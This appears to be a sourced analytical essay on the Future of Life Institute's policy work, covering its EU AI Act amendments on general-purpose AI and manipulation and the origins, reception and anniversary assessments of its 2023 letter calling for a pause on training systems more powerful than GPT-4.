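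The weapons campaigns also targeted one use of AI. The 2018 pledge opens with the need to distinguish "between acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI", and Tegmark's argument about stigma depends on that distinction, because people can find a killing machine repugnant while welcoming the same technology in a hospital. The pause letter set its limit by a system's power, whatever its purpose. It is harder to stigmatize a general-purpose model that millions of people already find useful.

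The pause was a milder demand than the weapons bans in two ways. It was temporary, whereas FLI wanted the bans to be permanent, and it left existing systems in use. The more important difference is who had to give something up. A company could keep every promise in the 2018 pledge and still refuse to pause, and until 2023 FLI had not asked the companies that signed its letters to stop their own core work.

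## Was it already lobbying on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT?

FLI was lobbying for rules on general-purpose AI by August 2021, nearly 16 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By March 2022 it had drafted legal amendments that would have placed duties on every company selling such systems in the European Union. Its weapons campaigns had placed little burden on AI developers, but these amendments would have applied to their main products.

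### Early work at the UN and in Washington

In June 2019 a UN panel chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma published recommendations on digital cooperation, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. According to the UN roadmap that followed, the UN then chose "champions" to coordinate discussion of them, selecting for experience, earlier contact with the panel and diversity. The UN's *List of Roundtable Participants* names Finland, France and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as champions for the recommendation on AI. FLI's timeline dates its appointment to June 2019, but the panel only reported that month, so the appointment probably came later.

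The role let FLI help run discussions but gave it no power over rules. It was also a useful credential, which FLI cited in its *FLI Position Paper on the OECD Survey to classify AI systems* (2022). The paper responded to a survey in which FLI staff classified GPT-3, among other systems.

In Washington, FLI lobbied for the National AI Initiative Act. On 24 March 2020, Tegmark wrote to the bill's House sponsors to offer FLI's "full support". In the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Support for H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), he praised provisions that would direct federal research money towards AI safety, require ethics statements from some grant applicants, and tell NIST, the US standards agency, to write a "voluntary risk management framework". He also supported American leadership in AI research. Congress passed a version of the bill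 at the start of 2021, as part of a defence law.

FLI then tried to influence the framework itself, which companies would not be legally required to follow. Its director of AI projects, Richard Mallah, spoke on a NIST workshop panel. Its US policy director, Jared Brown, kept asking for more federal money for safety and ethics research (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). Another FLI researcher, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, called the framework a "first step" and wanted it to include "AI loyalty", meaning that a system should be open about whose interests it serves (Jones, 2022, *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*).

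### The 2020 letter to the European Commission

In February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a White Paper proposing new binding requirements for high-risk AI. FLI's open letter is dated 14 June, which the journalist Samuel Stolton gave as the deadline for comments.

The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020) asked the Commission to consider AI "not just as it is now" but in the forms it was likely to take. It admitted that nobody could forecast how fast AI would progress, but said it was "easy to predict that it will occur". It also urged the Commission to stand firm against companies and think tanks that wanted weaker rules or played down the risks.

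More than 120 people signed, nearly all of them academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The published list shows no one affiliated with Google, DeepMind, Facebook or OpenAI, although company researchers had been prominent among the signatories in 2015 and 2017. Their absence is unsurprising, since the letter warned against corporate lobbying. The letter shows FLI starting to treat the industry as an opponent on regulation while still working with individual researchers.

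The demand was mild. The signatories proposed no specific rule and supported regulation in "high-risk application areas". A year later, FLI criticised that approach for missing general-purpose systems.

Even so, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, attacked the letter. In *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls*, Atkinson (2020) called the odds of AI becoming anywhere near intelligent in the foreseeable future "extremely low" and argued that existing product safety and liability law already covered most AI. He also accused the signatories of insincerity, arguing that if they really believed AI was such a threat, they should ask governments to "halt all funding of AI research at universities". Atkinson meant this as a taunt, but it is useful evidence that the letter did not call for a stop to AI research, since even a hostile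 reader found no such call in it.

### Why the draft AI Act missed general-purpose systems

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft adapted the approach of EU product safety law, in which a maker checks a product against legal requirements before selling it. An AI system's requirements depended on its intended use. The draft banned a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, many of them defined by eight listed areas that included education and employment. Most other systems had light transparency duties or none.

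A regulator would classify a system by its "intended purpose", the use its provider had specified. A program for ranking job applicants would be high-risk and a spam filter would not. GPT-3 could be the basis for either, and OpenAI did not sell it specifically for one or the other, so it had no single purpose to classify. The Mozilla Foundation said the draft "effectively exempted" developers of such models from several requirements. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, described the later effort to include these models as "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole".

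The duties fell instead on companies that built products with general-purpose models. Suppose a small recruitment company used GPT-3 to build a program for ranking job applicants. It would have to show that the program was accurate and secure, although it had not trained GPT-3 and could not inspect it. OpenAI had trained the model and could inspect it, but would have no duties to the regulator.

### FLI's amendments on general-purpose AI

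FLI set out its objections in the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021. It warned that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", according to *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, a reading note on a Utrecht digital ethics site. FLI therefore wanted providers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, instead of a short list of stated purposes. For example, the *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021) said the draft Act would regulate an AI that assessed students but ignore the same AI's biased recommendations of educational materials.

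The Utrecht note raised the difficulty that a general system may have an unlimited number of foreseeable misuses. FLI partly conceded this in 2022, acknowledging that developers could not foresee every use but arguing that they were still better placed than anyone else to try.

In its boldest proposal of 2021, FLI wanted the planned European AI Board to be able to change the Act "on its own and without restrictions", according to a second Utrecht note, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, which criticized this as too much power for one body. By March 2022, FLI was asking only that the board monitor general-purpose AI and give advice.

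In late 2021, Slovenia chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, and added an article on general-purpose systems to the draft. FLI thought the article inadequate. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof unless it regulates* (2022), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and FLI's Risto Uuk argued that the new text "still fails to address the harms".

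FLI's own wording appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published that March. It defined a general-purpose system as one that performs "generally applicable functions", such as translation or answering questions, and can have many intended and unintended purposes. It then proposed three new articles:

- Article 4a would make providers meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to customers, keep checking for new risks and register their systems with the EU.
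- Article 4b would require an assessment, involving an independent body approved by a government, before a provider put a system on the market.
- Article 4c would treat the original developer as the provider unless another company had taken on that role, for instance by substantially modifying the system.

FLI argued that a single flaw in a widely used model could spread to hundreds of products. Its May 2022 paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, which contained the same amendments, cited GPT-3's anti-Muslim bias and its unexpected ability to write simple programs. FLI took another argument from ALLAI, a responsible-AI group, which had warned that the draft would leave small European companies with duties they might be unable to meet. FLI did not argue for these amendments by warning of human extinction, but Jones wrote in the May newsletter that it hoped they would encourage "a culture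 of safety as these systems grow increasingly powerful".

The amendments were too broad. Unlike the pause letter, they set no minimum size or capability, so a modest speech recognition system with several uses could have needed the same outside assessment as GPT-3.

### FLI's amendments on manipulation

The Commission's draft banned AI that used "subliminal techniques" or exploited people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

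FLI thought the word "subliminal" would make the ban nearly useless. Uuk explained in FLI's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (January 2022) that a stimulus is subliminal only if people cannot consciously perceive it, which usually means showing it for less than 50 milliseconds. He imagined an AI that used sensors to work out when someone was thirsty and then showed them an advert for Coca-Cola. The person might not know why the advert had appeared, but they could see it, so the ban would not apply.

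Uuk recommended removing the reference to subliminal techniques and adding societal harm. Manipulating voters, for example, might badly damage an election while doing little harm to any one person. In March FLI also proposed dropping the words "in order to", since a company can distort behaviour without meaning to. It cited internal Facebook research from 2018, which found that 64% of joins to extremist groups resulted from automated recommendations.

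FLI's replacement text would have banned any AI system that significantly distorts behaviour "or causes or is likely to cause" significant harm. Read literally, the first "or" extends the ban to harmful systems that do not manipulate anyone. FLI can hardly have intended this, because its justification concerned only manipulation.

Uuk listed the consumer organisation BEUC, European Digital Rights, Amnesty International and the Electronic Privacy Information Center as other critics of various parts of the same clause, and noted that Facebook and Google had complained that "subliminal" was unclear.

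### The Brussels office

FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, the same year it received its large donation. Mark Brakel, a former diplomat, joined in May and led a team of three. Uuk ran a newsletter on the Act, and FLI set up a website to track the legislation.

On 21 March 2022 Tegmark spoke by video link at a European Parliament hearing on the Act, FLI's first appearance there. He said the draft was not "future proof" and that its standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity should apply to general-purpose systems. Catelijne Muller, ALLAI's president, argued similarly, comparing AI to chemicals, whose makers are responsible even when they do not know how customers will use them. Russell called the exemption "puzzling". Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, wanted "as few exclusions as possible".

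FLI followed the hearing with a workshop for parliamentary assistants. In May, France, which had taken over the Council presidency, proposed requiring developers of general-purpose systems to manage risks and meet standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. FLI announced this under the headline "France backs major FLI position". The proposal matched much of what FLI wanted, but France was revising an article that Slovenia had introduced, and several other governments had commented on it.

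A Politico article, summarised by the Armenian news site NEWS.am, gives an outside view of the office. According to the summary, FLI had influenced some of the Act's most controversial elements over the previous year, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side, and had played on European fears of American and Chinese technological dominance. Some people worried that FLI would distract lawmakers from more pressing problems, but most agreed that it had been effective.

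Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, described FLI's staff as "rather pragmatic" and credited them with "legal and technical expertise", though he also found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". Zenner worked on the Act and could see how FLI operated, but he was not a detached observer, because Voss had proposed a version of FLI's recommendation on general-purpose systems in his draft opinion, as FLI acknowledged.

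The undated summary mentions Elon Musk's mass layoffs at Twitter but not ChatGPT, so Politico probably published its article in the few weeks between the start of the layoffs in early November 2022 and ChatGPT's release. The activities it describes certainly began earlier.

### What reached the final Act

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. The table compares it with FLI's main proposals from before ChatGPT.

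| FLI's proposal | Commission draft, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default | No such category | Sets duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| Apply accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity standards to all general-purpose systems | High-risk systems only | Mainly documentation duties for most models; testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity for the most powerful |
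| Require outside assessment of general-purpose systems before sale | No such duty | No general duty |
| Ban manipulation by any technique | Subliminal techniques, or exploiting age or disability | Adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" |
| Drop the need to prove intent | "In order to" distort behaviour | Covers either the objective or the effect |
| Count harm to society at large | Physical or psychological harm to a person | Significant harm to a person or group |
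| Let the Commission add high-risk uses outside the eight listed areas | No | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | No specific provision | Applies EU whistleblower protection |

FLI got much of what it wanted on scope and manipulation but lost on outside assessment, its most demanding proposal. After ChatGPT's release, it recommended third-party assessment again for the final negotiations (Future of Life Institute, 2023). Even on manipulation, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) complained in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that the law still lacked precise definitions of its key terms.

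A match between a proposal and a law does not show that one caused the other. FLI took part of its case from ALLAI, and said it had developed its position with researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's centre at Berkeley. The Mozilla Foundation also wanted to divide responsibility between developers and the companies that adapt their models. Other organisations concerned with extreme risks also responded to the Commission. *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2020) and *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) date from the same month as FLI's foresight letter. Several of the same Cambridge researchers commented on the draft Act a year later in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke,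 Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021).

Officials had been negotiating over general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT launched. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* credits the launch with putting the subject "squarely on the political agenda", which is true of heads of government and the press. The Council was one week from finalising its position when ChatGPT appeared, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which cites Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission. The Council's text of December 2022 included general-purpose systems but left their exact duties for the Commission to settle later. Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reported that Microsoft opposed a separate section on these systems. Microsoft had lost that argument before most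 people had heard of ChatGPT.

Later events did more to shape the duties themselves. Mazzini described "enormous time pressure" in 2023, and the final Act has a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to pose if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. FLI's 2022 amendments had no such tier. Companies also pushed in the opposite direction to FLI, including the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which lobbied the French and German governments, according to Social Europe.

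At most, the evidence supports the claim that FLI helped get general-purpose AI into the Act, as one of several groups and politicians who wanted it there. Showing that FLI was decisive would require evidence from the officials who wrote the Slovenian and French texts.

### Did FLI ask anyone to slow down?

FLI did not ask for a slowdown or pause in general AI development in any of these letters, newsletters and position papers from 2020 to 2022. The only moratorium it called for was on lethal autonomous weapons, in a 2021 magazine article by Russell, Tegmark, Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky. Someone at FLI may have suggested a wider pause in a podcast or a private meeting, but it was not part of the institute's public case to lawmakers.

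In March 2022 FLI even treated slower AI progress as a drawback. It proposed a single EU-wide "sandbox", a scheme in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, because it said separate national schemes risked "slowing down AI development". The newsletter that reported Tegmark's appearance in Parliament also promoted an interview with the founders of Anthropic, and explained without criticism that the company trained large models to study their safety.

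FLI may have chosen its arguments to suit Brussels, where a small lobby would gain little by opposing innovation. If so, its staff could have worried about the pace of AI well before they said so in public, and what changed in 2023 would be FLI's public demands more than its staff's private beliefs.

FLI's closest proposal to a pause was Article 4b, which it put forward a year before the pause letter. The article would have barred companies from selling a general-purpose system in the EU until the system passed an assessment. This would have restricted developers' main business, but it applied only to EU sales and ended once the system passed. OpenAI could have complied fully and kept training larger models.

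## What did the pause letter ask for, and how did the institute explain it?

In its roughly 600-word pause letter, FLI asked for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and for new laws and public bodies to govern them. The pause was a new demand for FLI, but most of the governance measures had precedents in its earlier work.

### A pause with conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

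During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. The signatories wanted a retreat from the race towards ever larger models with unpredictable abilities, not "a pause on AI development in general". They asked researchers to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. FLI later added that the pause would not affect products already on the market.

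It is less clear when the pause would have ended. The signatories wanted companies to develop powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and the protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody could promise to meet those standards in six months. By April, FLI was describing its request as a pause "until they have protocols in place" that meet this standard, so six months was a minimum and the pause had no fixed end.

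In a footnote, FLI claimed "ample legal precedent" for requiring AI systems to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but the only example it gives there sets a weaker standard. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, say that AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". Regulators accept the risk from cars as reasonable, for example, though few people would call cars safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

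The signatories also quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast their computing power grew. They replied, "That point is now." But the letter called for a halt, while OpenAI had suggested slower growth. FLI likewise went beyond what the Asilomar principle on planning called for.

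### The letter beside FLI's earlier demands

The table compares the letter's demands, including its seven governance measures, with those in the FLI documents from 2015 to 2022 described in earlier sections. "New" means none of those documents contains the demand.

| Pause letter | Closest earlier demand | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a "profound change in the history of life on Earth" with matching care | Asilomar principle 20 | Quoted word for word |
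| End the "out-of-control race" between developers | Asilomar principle 5, on cooperating over safety standards | Stronger |
| Pause training above GPT-4's level | None | New |
| Impose a government moratorium if companies do not pause | Weapons bans only | New for general AI |
| Set up regulatory authorities for AI | A stronger European AI Board | Extends the EU work |
| Track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | An EU register of general-purpose systems | Tracking computing power is new |
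| Watermark AI output and trace leaked models | None | New |
| Audit and certify AI systems | Article 4b of the EU amendments | Repeats the EU work |
| Make someone liable for harm caused by AI | Support for an EU liability directive, on FLI's own account | Repeats the EU work |
| Fund technical safety research publicly | 2015 research letter; support for the US bill in 2020 | Repeated |
| Build institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Economists' letters of 2015 and 2016 on FLI's site | Old topic, wider demand |

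Most rows show continuity with FLI's past, but the rows aren't equally important. The pause and watermarking were both new, yet nobody would call FLI's support for watermarking a pivot. FLI put the call for a pause in the sentence above the letter's text, and that call made the headlines.

FLI itself overstated the continuity. In the institute's newsletter piece *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, Akhil (2023) repeated the condition about being confident of positive effects and claimed that FLI shared "this view" with more than 5,000 scientists who had signed the Asilomar principles, but the principles contain no such condition.

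### FLI's answers to common questions

On 31 March, FLI published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It promised to keep updating the FAQs, so some of the wording may date from after that day. FLI explained that its staff had written the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

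FLI's "central hope" was that the competing companies would "take a pause to instead coordinate on how they can proceed more safely". It believed that the companies would like a pause, but that each feared falling behind if it stopped alone, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that fear. FLI had reasoned the same way about a race to build autonomous weapons. But its evidence that the companies wanted a pause was weak, because their leaders had acknowledged risks and called for regulation, which is different from wanting to stop.

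Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI replied that most researchers considered a training run's total computation a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which FLI did not specify.

A chart in Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published on 12 April, suggests how such a threshold would have worked. It includes an outside estimate that OpenAI used about eight times as much computation to train GPT-4 as Google used for Minerva, the next largest model on the chart. If the limit had matched GPT-4 and the estimate was right, a company at Minerva's level could have scaled up eightfold before reaching it. OpenAI would have had to stop at once. (OpenAI had not disclosed its figure, and competitors may have been training larger models in private.)

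Some people suspected that Elon Musk, who signed the letter and whose foundation was a major donor to FLI, wanted to slow down a competitor. Tegmark called this "hilarious" and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "This is not about one company," he added. He may well have been right about the motive, but his reply is less convincing because a threshold at GPT-4's level would have affected one company first. FLI answered the worry about competitors by saying that six months would be too short for anyone to catch up.

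FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. The conference was held in the same place as FLI's own 2017 meeting. Scientists worried about safety had halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the conference, scientists and government experts prohibited certain experiments and agreed on rules for the rest, which FLI credited with "huge progress in biotechnology". The example shows that researchers can stop promising work and restart it under rules. But those scientists had halted their own experiments, whereas in 2023 a non-profit was asking companies to halt work whose results they were already selling.

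FLI also had to answer the charge that it ignored the harm AI was already doing. It listed governance efforts that it had supported:

- NIST's AI risk framework
- action by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, against misleading claims about AI
- the EU's AI Act and liability directive
- arms control for autonomous weapons at the UN and elsewhere

FLI cited its own record to defend itself, so the list alone is weak evidence. Documents from before 2023 confirm its work on the NIST framework, the AI Act and weapons, but FLI gave no details about the other two items. FLI was answering a charge of neglecting present harms, so even the accurate items do not show that it had ever wanted a pause.

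FLI's explanations also covered more kinds of harm than the letter did. The signatories asked whether machines should spread propaganda, take all the jobs, replace humans or escape human control. The letter does not mention bias or discrimination, but FLI included both in the FAQ and its newsletter of the same date.

### The April recommendations

FLI addressed *Policymaking in the Pause* to governments and meant it to apply "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". Like the letter, it lists seven measures, but FLI left out institutions for coping with economic and political disruption and split watermarking into two proposals, one for tracing leaked models and one for identifying AI-generated content.

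Several proposals were much more specific than the letter:

- Independent auditors would have to certify certain systems before release, including general-purpose ones and those trained with large amounts of computing power.
- Governments would make access to large amounts of AI computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. Chips would contain software to alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.
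- Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that they would have to pay even if they had not been negligent.
- If a country set up a national AI laboratory, at least 25% of its resources would go to technical safety projects.

Much of this came from FLI's work before ChatGPT. FLI suggested basing the audits on the EU's draft rules and again cited evidence that language models associate Muslims with violence. Its proposed "duty of loyalty" for AI that gives financial or legal advice resembles the "AI loyalty" that one of its researchers wanted in the NIST framework in 2022.

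But FLI had become less satisfied with voluntary rules. In 2020 Tegmark had praised the plan for a voluntary NIST framework, but FLI now objected that the finished framework let organisations simply "accept" the risks they created for society.

The proposal on computing power may be a bigger change than the pause itself. It would control training and has no end date, whereas Article 4b covered only sales in the EU. A company could continue as before once a six-month pause ended, but a permanent requirement to assess risks before training would still apply. FLI admitted that governments might not manage all seven measures in six months, but argued that the pause would "hold the moving target still" while they tried.

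### Who signed, and who did not

FLI listed the most prominent signatories in a PDF of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that it made on 5 May. They include Bengio, Russell, Musk, Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. All five of FLI's founders signed, as did the directors of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and CSER. So did The Anh Han, the Teesside researcher whose work on AI races FLI had funded in 2018.

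No head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta is on that list. It includes three DeepMind researchers, one of whom, Victoria Krakovna, co-founded FLI. The AI company heads who did sign, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, ran smaller firms. In 2015, DeepMind's three founders and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory all signed FLI's letter on research.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Many other leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed the statement too, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). The statement did not call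 on developers to stop anything, which is a more likely reason for the difference than nuance. A lack of nuance can hardly have been the main obstacle, since the statement was no more precise than FLI's letter.

### What the signatories wanted

People who signed the letter did not necessarily want a pause. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), looked into this for a university course in spring 2023. For their paper, *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%. They interviewed 21 people, and the others filled in questionnaires.

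Almost none of the respondents had much hope that developers would pause for six months, and most did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter warn about. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect a six-month pause". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

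They signed anyway because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted someone to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a British robotics professor, was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted to warn the public. They worried about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of large companies.

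A minority wanted the pause the letter asked for, or something stricter. Reiner thought it wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". James Koppel opposed building any system more powerful than GPT-4, arguing that even a 1% chance of human extinction was reason enough not to.

Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their study had a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". They approached only early signatories, many of them at their own university, and about three quarters did not contribute. The paper was not peer reviewed. The study cannot establish what proportion of all signatories wanted a pause, but it does show that some well-informed people signed without wanting or expecting one, so the total number of signatures is not a reliable measure of support for a pause.

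FLI acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". Its new demand therefore had less firm support than the Asilomar principles.

### Objections from researchers FLI had cited

The first work FLI cited in the letter was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023), an AI research institute.

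They agreed with some of the letter, including watermarking and the view that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide society's future. But they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for it. They accused FLI of longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the distant future, and said the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, such as worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products do.

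The complaint is only partly fair. The signatories did ask about propaganda and wanted tools to identify synthetic media, which the four critics had just endorsed. But the letter doesn't mention exploited workers or the use of people's data without consent. The critics also noticed that an FLI footnote listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, although its harm was real and well documented.

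Reuters reported similar objections from Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI had also cited. She had argued that present-day AI could worsen risks such as climate change and nuclear war, and that it "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was also cited but defended the letter.

Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He defended the letter's citations by saying that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This defence does not work for the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. FLI cited it in support of a sentence about the risks of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and its authors rejected that description of AI.

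### False names and conflicting totals

FLI dates the letter 22 March, but DAIR says it was published on 28 March. FLI had been collecting signatures under an embargo when someone shared the letter on social media, and pranksters added false names. These included Xi Jinping and Meta's Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, which cites a Vice report. LeCun said publicly that he did not support the letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.

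FLI then began to verify new signatories. It assured readers that everyone "on top of the list", where the famous names appeared, was genuine, but it gave no such assurance about the thousands below them.

The published totals vary widely. Kahn (2023), writing in Fortune on 29 March, reported more than 1,100 signatories.

| Date | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | More than 1,100 | Kahn |
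| 31 March 2023 | More than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 31 March 2023 | More than 2,000 | DAIR |
| 31 March 2023 | Over 30,000 | Akhil, in FLI's newsletter |
| April 2023 | Over 20,000 | FLI's policy recommendations |
| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | FLI's PDF of the letter |
| Around May 2023 | Over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| 2026 | 31,810 | FLI's website |

The counts differ partly because people kept signing, but that doesn't explain why sources gave such different figures on 31 March, or why FLI's own total fell from 30,000 to 20,000 in April. The most likely explanation is that the highest figures include every name entered in the online form, while the lower ones include only names that FLI had checked and published, though no source confirms this. The website's figure is the safest to use, because FLI has had years to remove false entries.

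### The first response from lawmakers

FLI reported quick results in the newsletter *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023). Twelve members of the European Parliament, "spurred on" by the letter, called for a world summit on AI and for specific rules in the AI Act for foundation models (large models on which companies build other products). Three international standards bodies cited the letter, and members of a US Senate subcommittee discussed it with expert witnesses. This is FLI's account of its own success, but even in that account the European lawmakers did not ask for a pause.

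FLI noted in the FAQ that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US non-profit, had asked the Federal Trade Commission that same week to stop new GPT releases. FLI presented this as part of momentum that went "far beyond" its own efforts. However, the two appeals were not fully independent, because the center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the pause letter.

### Which parts of FLI did the letter change?

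The letter shows no sign of a new mission. FLI still promised "a flourishing future with AI", and since at least March 2022 it had described its purpose as steering technology.

FLI's methods were also mostly familiar. It had been publishing open letters with famous signatories since 2015 and detailed advice for lawmakers since at least 2021. But while FLI had negotiated the text of the Asilomar principles with the leading developers, it wrote the pause letter with a few advisers and gave everyone else a finished version to sign.

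The pause letter's demands were different in kind from FLI's earlier ones, all of which OpenAI could have met while continuing to train larger models. In its April recommendations, FLI asked governments to establish lasting control over training, which makes the letter harder to dismiss as a gesture.

FLI had addressed companies and governments before, but it now directed its main demand at what it called "a very small pool of actors", some of whom had helped to organise its first conference and edit its principles. This change followed from the new demand, since the leading developers were unlikely to help write a letter telling them to stop.

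## How did the institute assess the letter on its anniversaries?

FLI assessed the pause letter after six months and again after one year. Both times it acknowledged that no pause had happened and credited the letter with starting or advancing a public debate. It seems to have published nothing similar on the second or third anniversary, but it returned to the letter in 2026, when AI companies began asking for ways to slow down.

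### The first six months

FLI first commented on the results after two months. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. FLI, which supported the statement but had not written it, used the occasion to repeat its own demands. It complained in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". It asked again for a pause, this time on systems that "significantly exceed the current state-of-the-art", and gave no end date. It also wanted audits before large training runs, government approval before release and an international body modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog.

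In its six-month assessment, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (21 September 2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It then listed what had happened since: the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had shown public concern. FLI did not say that the letter had caused any of this, though a reader could easily take the list that way.

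The claim about the global conversation is hard to reconcile with FLI's own history, because the heads of leading AI laboratories had already backed its 2015 research letter. FLI could fairly have claimed that the pause letter brought the subject to many more people.

In September, FLI asked governments to register large concentrations of computing power, audit powerful systems and license their release, but it did not ask for a second pause. Aguirre said that leaders needed the ability to "steer and halt development when it becomes dangerous", and that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

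Eight prominent signatories added statements, and they disagreed about how much had changed. Stuart Russell had earlier compared humanity's response to AI to an out-of-office reply sent to approaching aliens. He now thought governments had "returned to the office" and read the message. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He pointed out that no new laws had passed and no major company had promised to disclose its training data. FLI published his criticism alongside the praise, which makes the release more useful than most organisations' accounts of their own campaigns.

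### Had FLI expected a pause?

Tegmark described the letter's purpose differently from FLI's March FAQ, in which the "central hope" was that companies would pause and coordinate. In the Semafor article *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) asked him what he had been trying to accomplish. He answered that many people were anxious about AI but feared "being branded Luddite scaremongers". His "key goal" was to "legitimize" that anxiety, so that people would feel safe discussing whether to slow down. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he said, and called himself "overwhelmed by the success of the letter".

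Tegmark had also not expected companies to stop work on models more powerful than GPT-4, according to The Guardian (2023). He explained that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Tallinn gave a similar account in the September release, saying he had supported the letter to make experts' fears "known to the world" and see how people responded.

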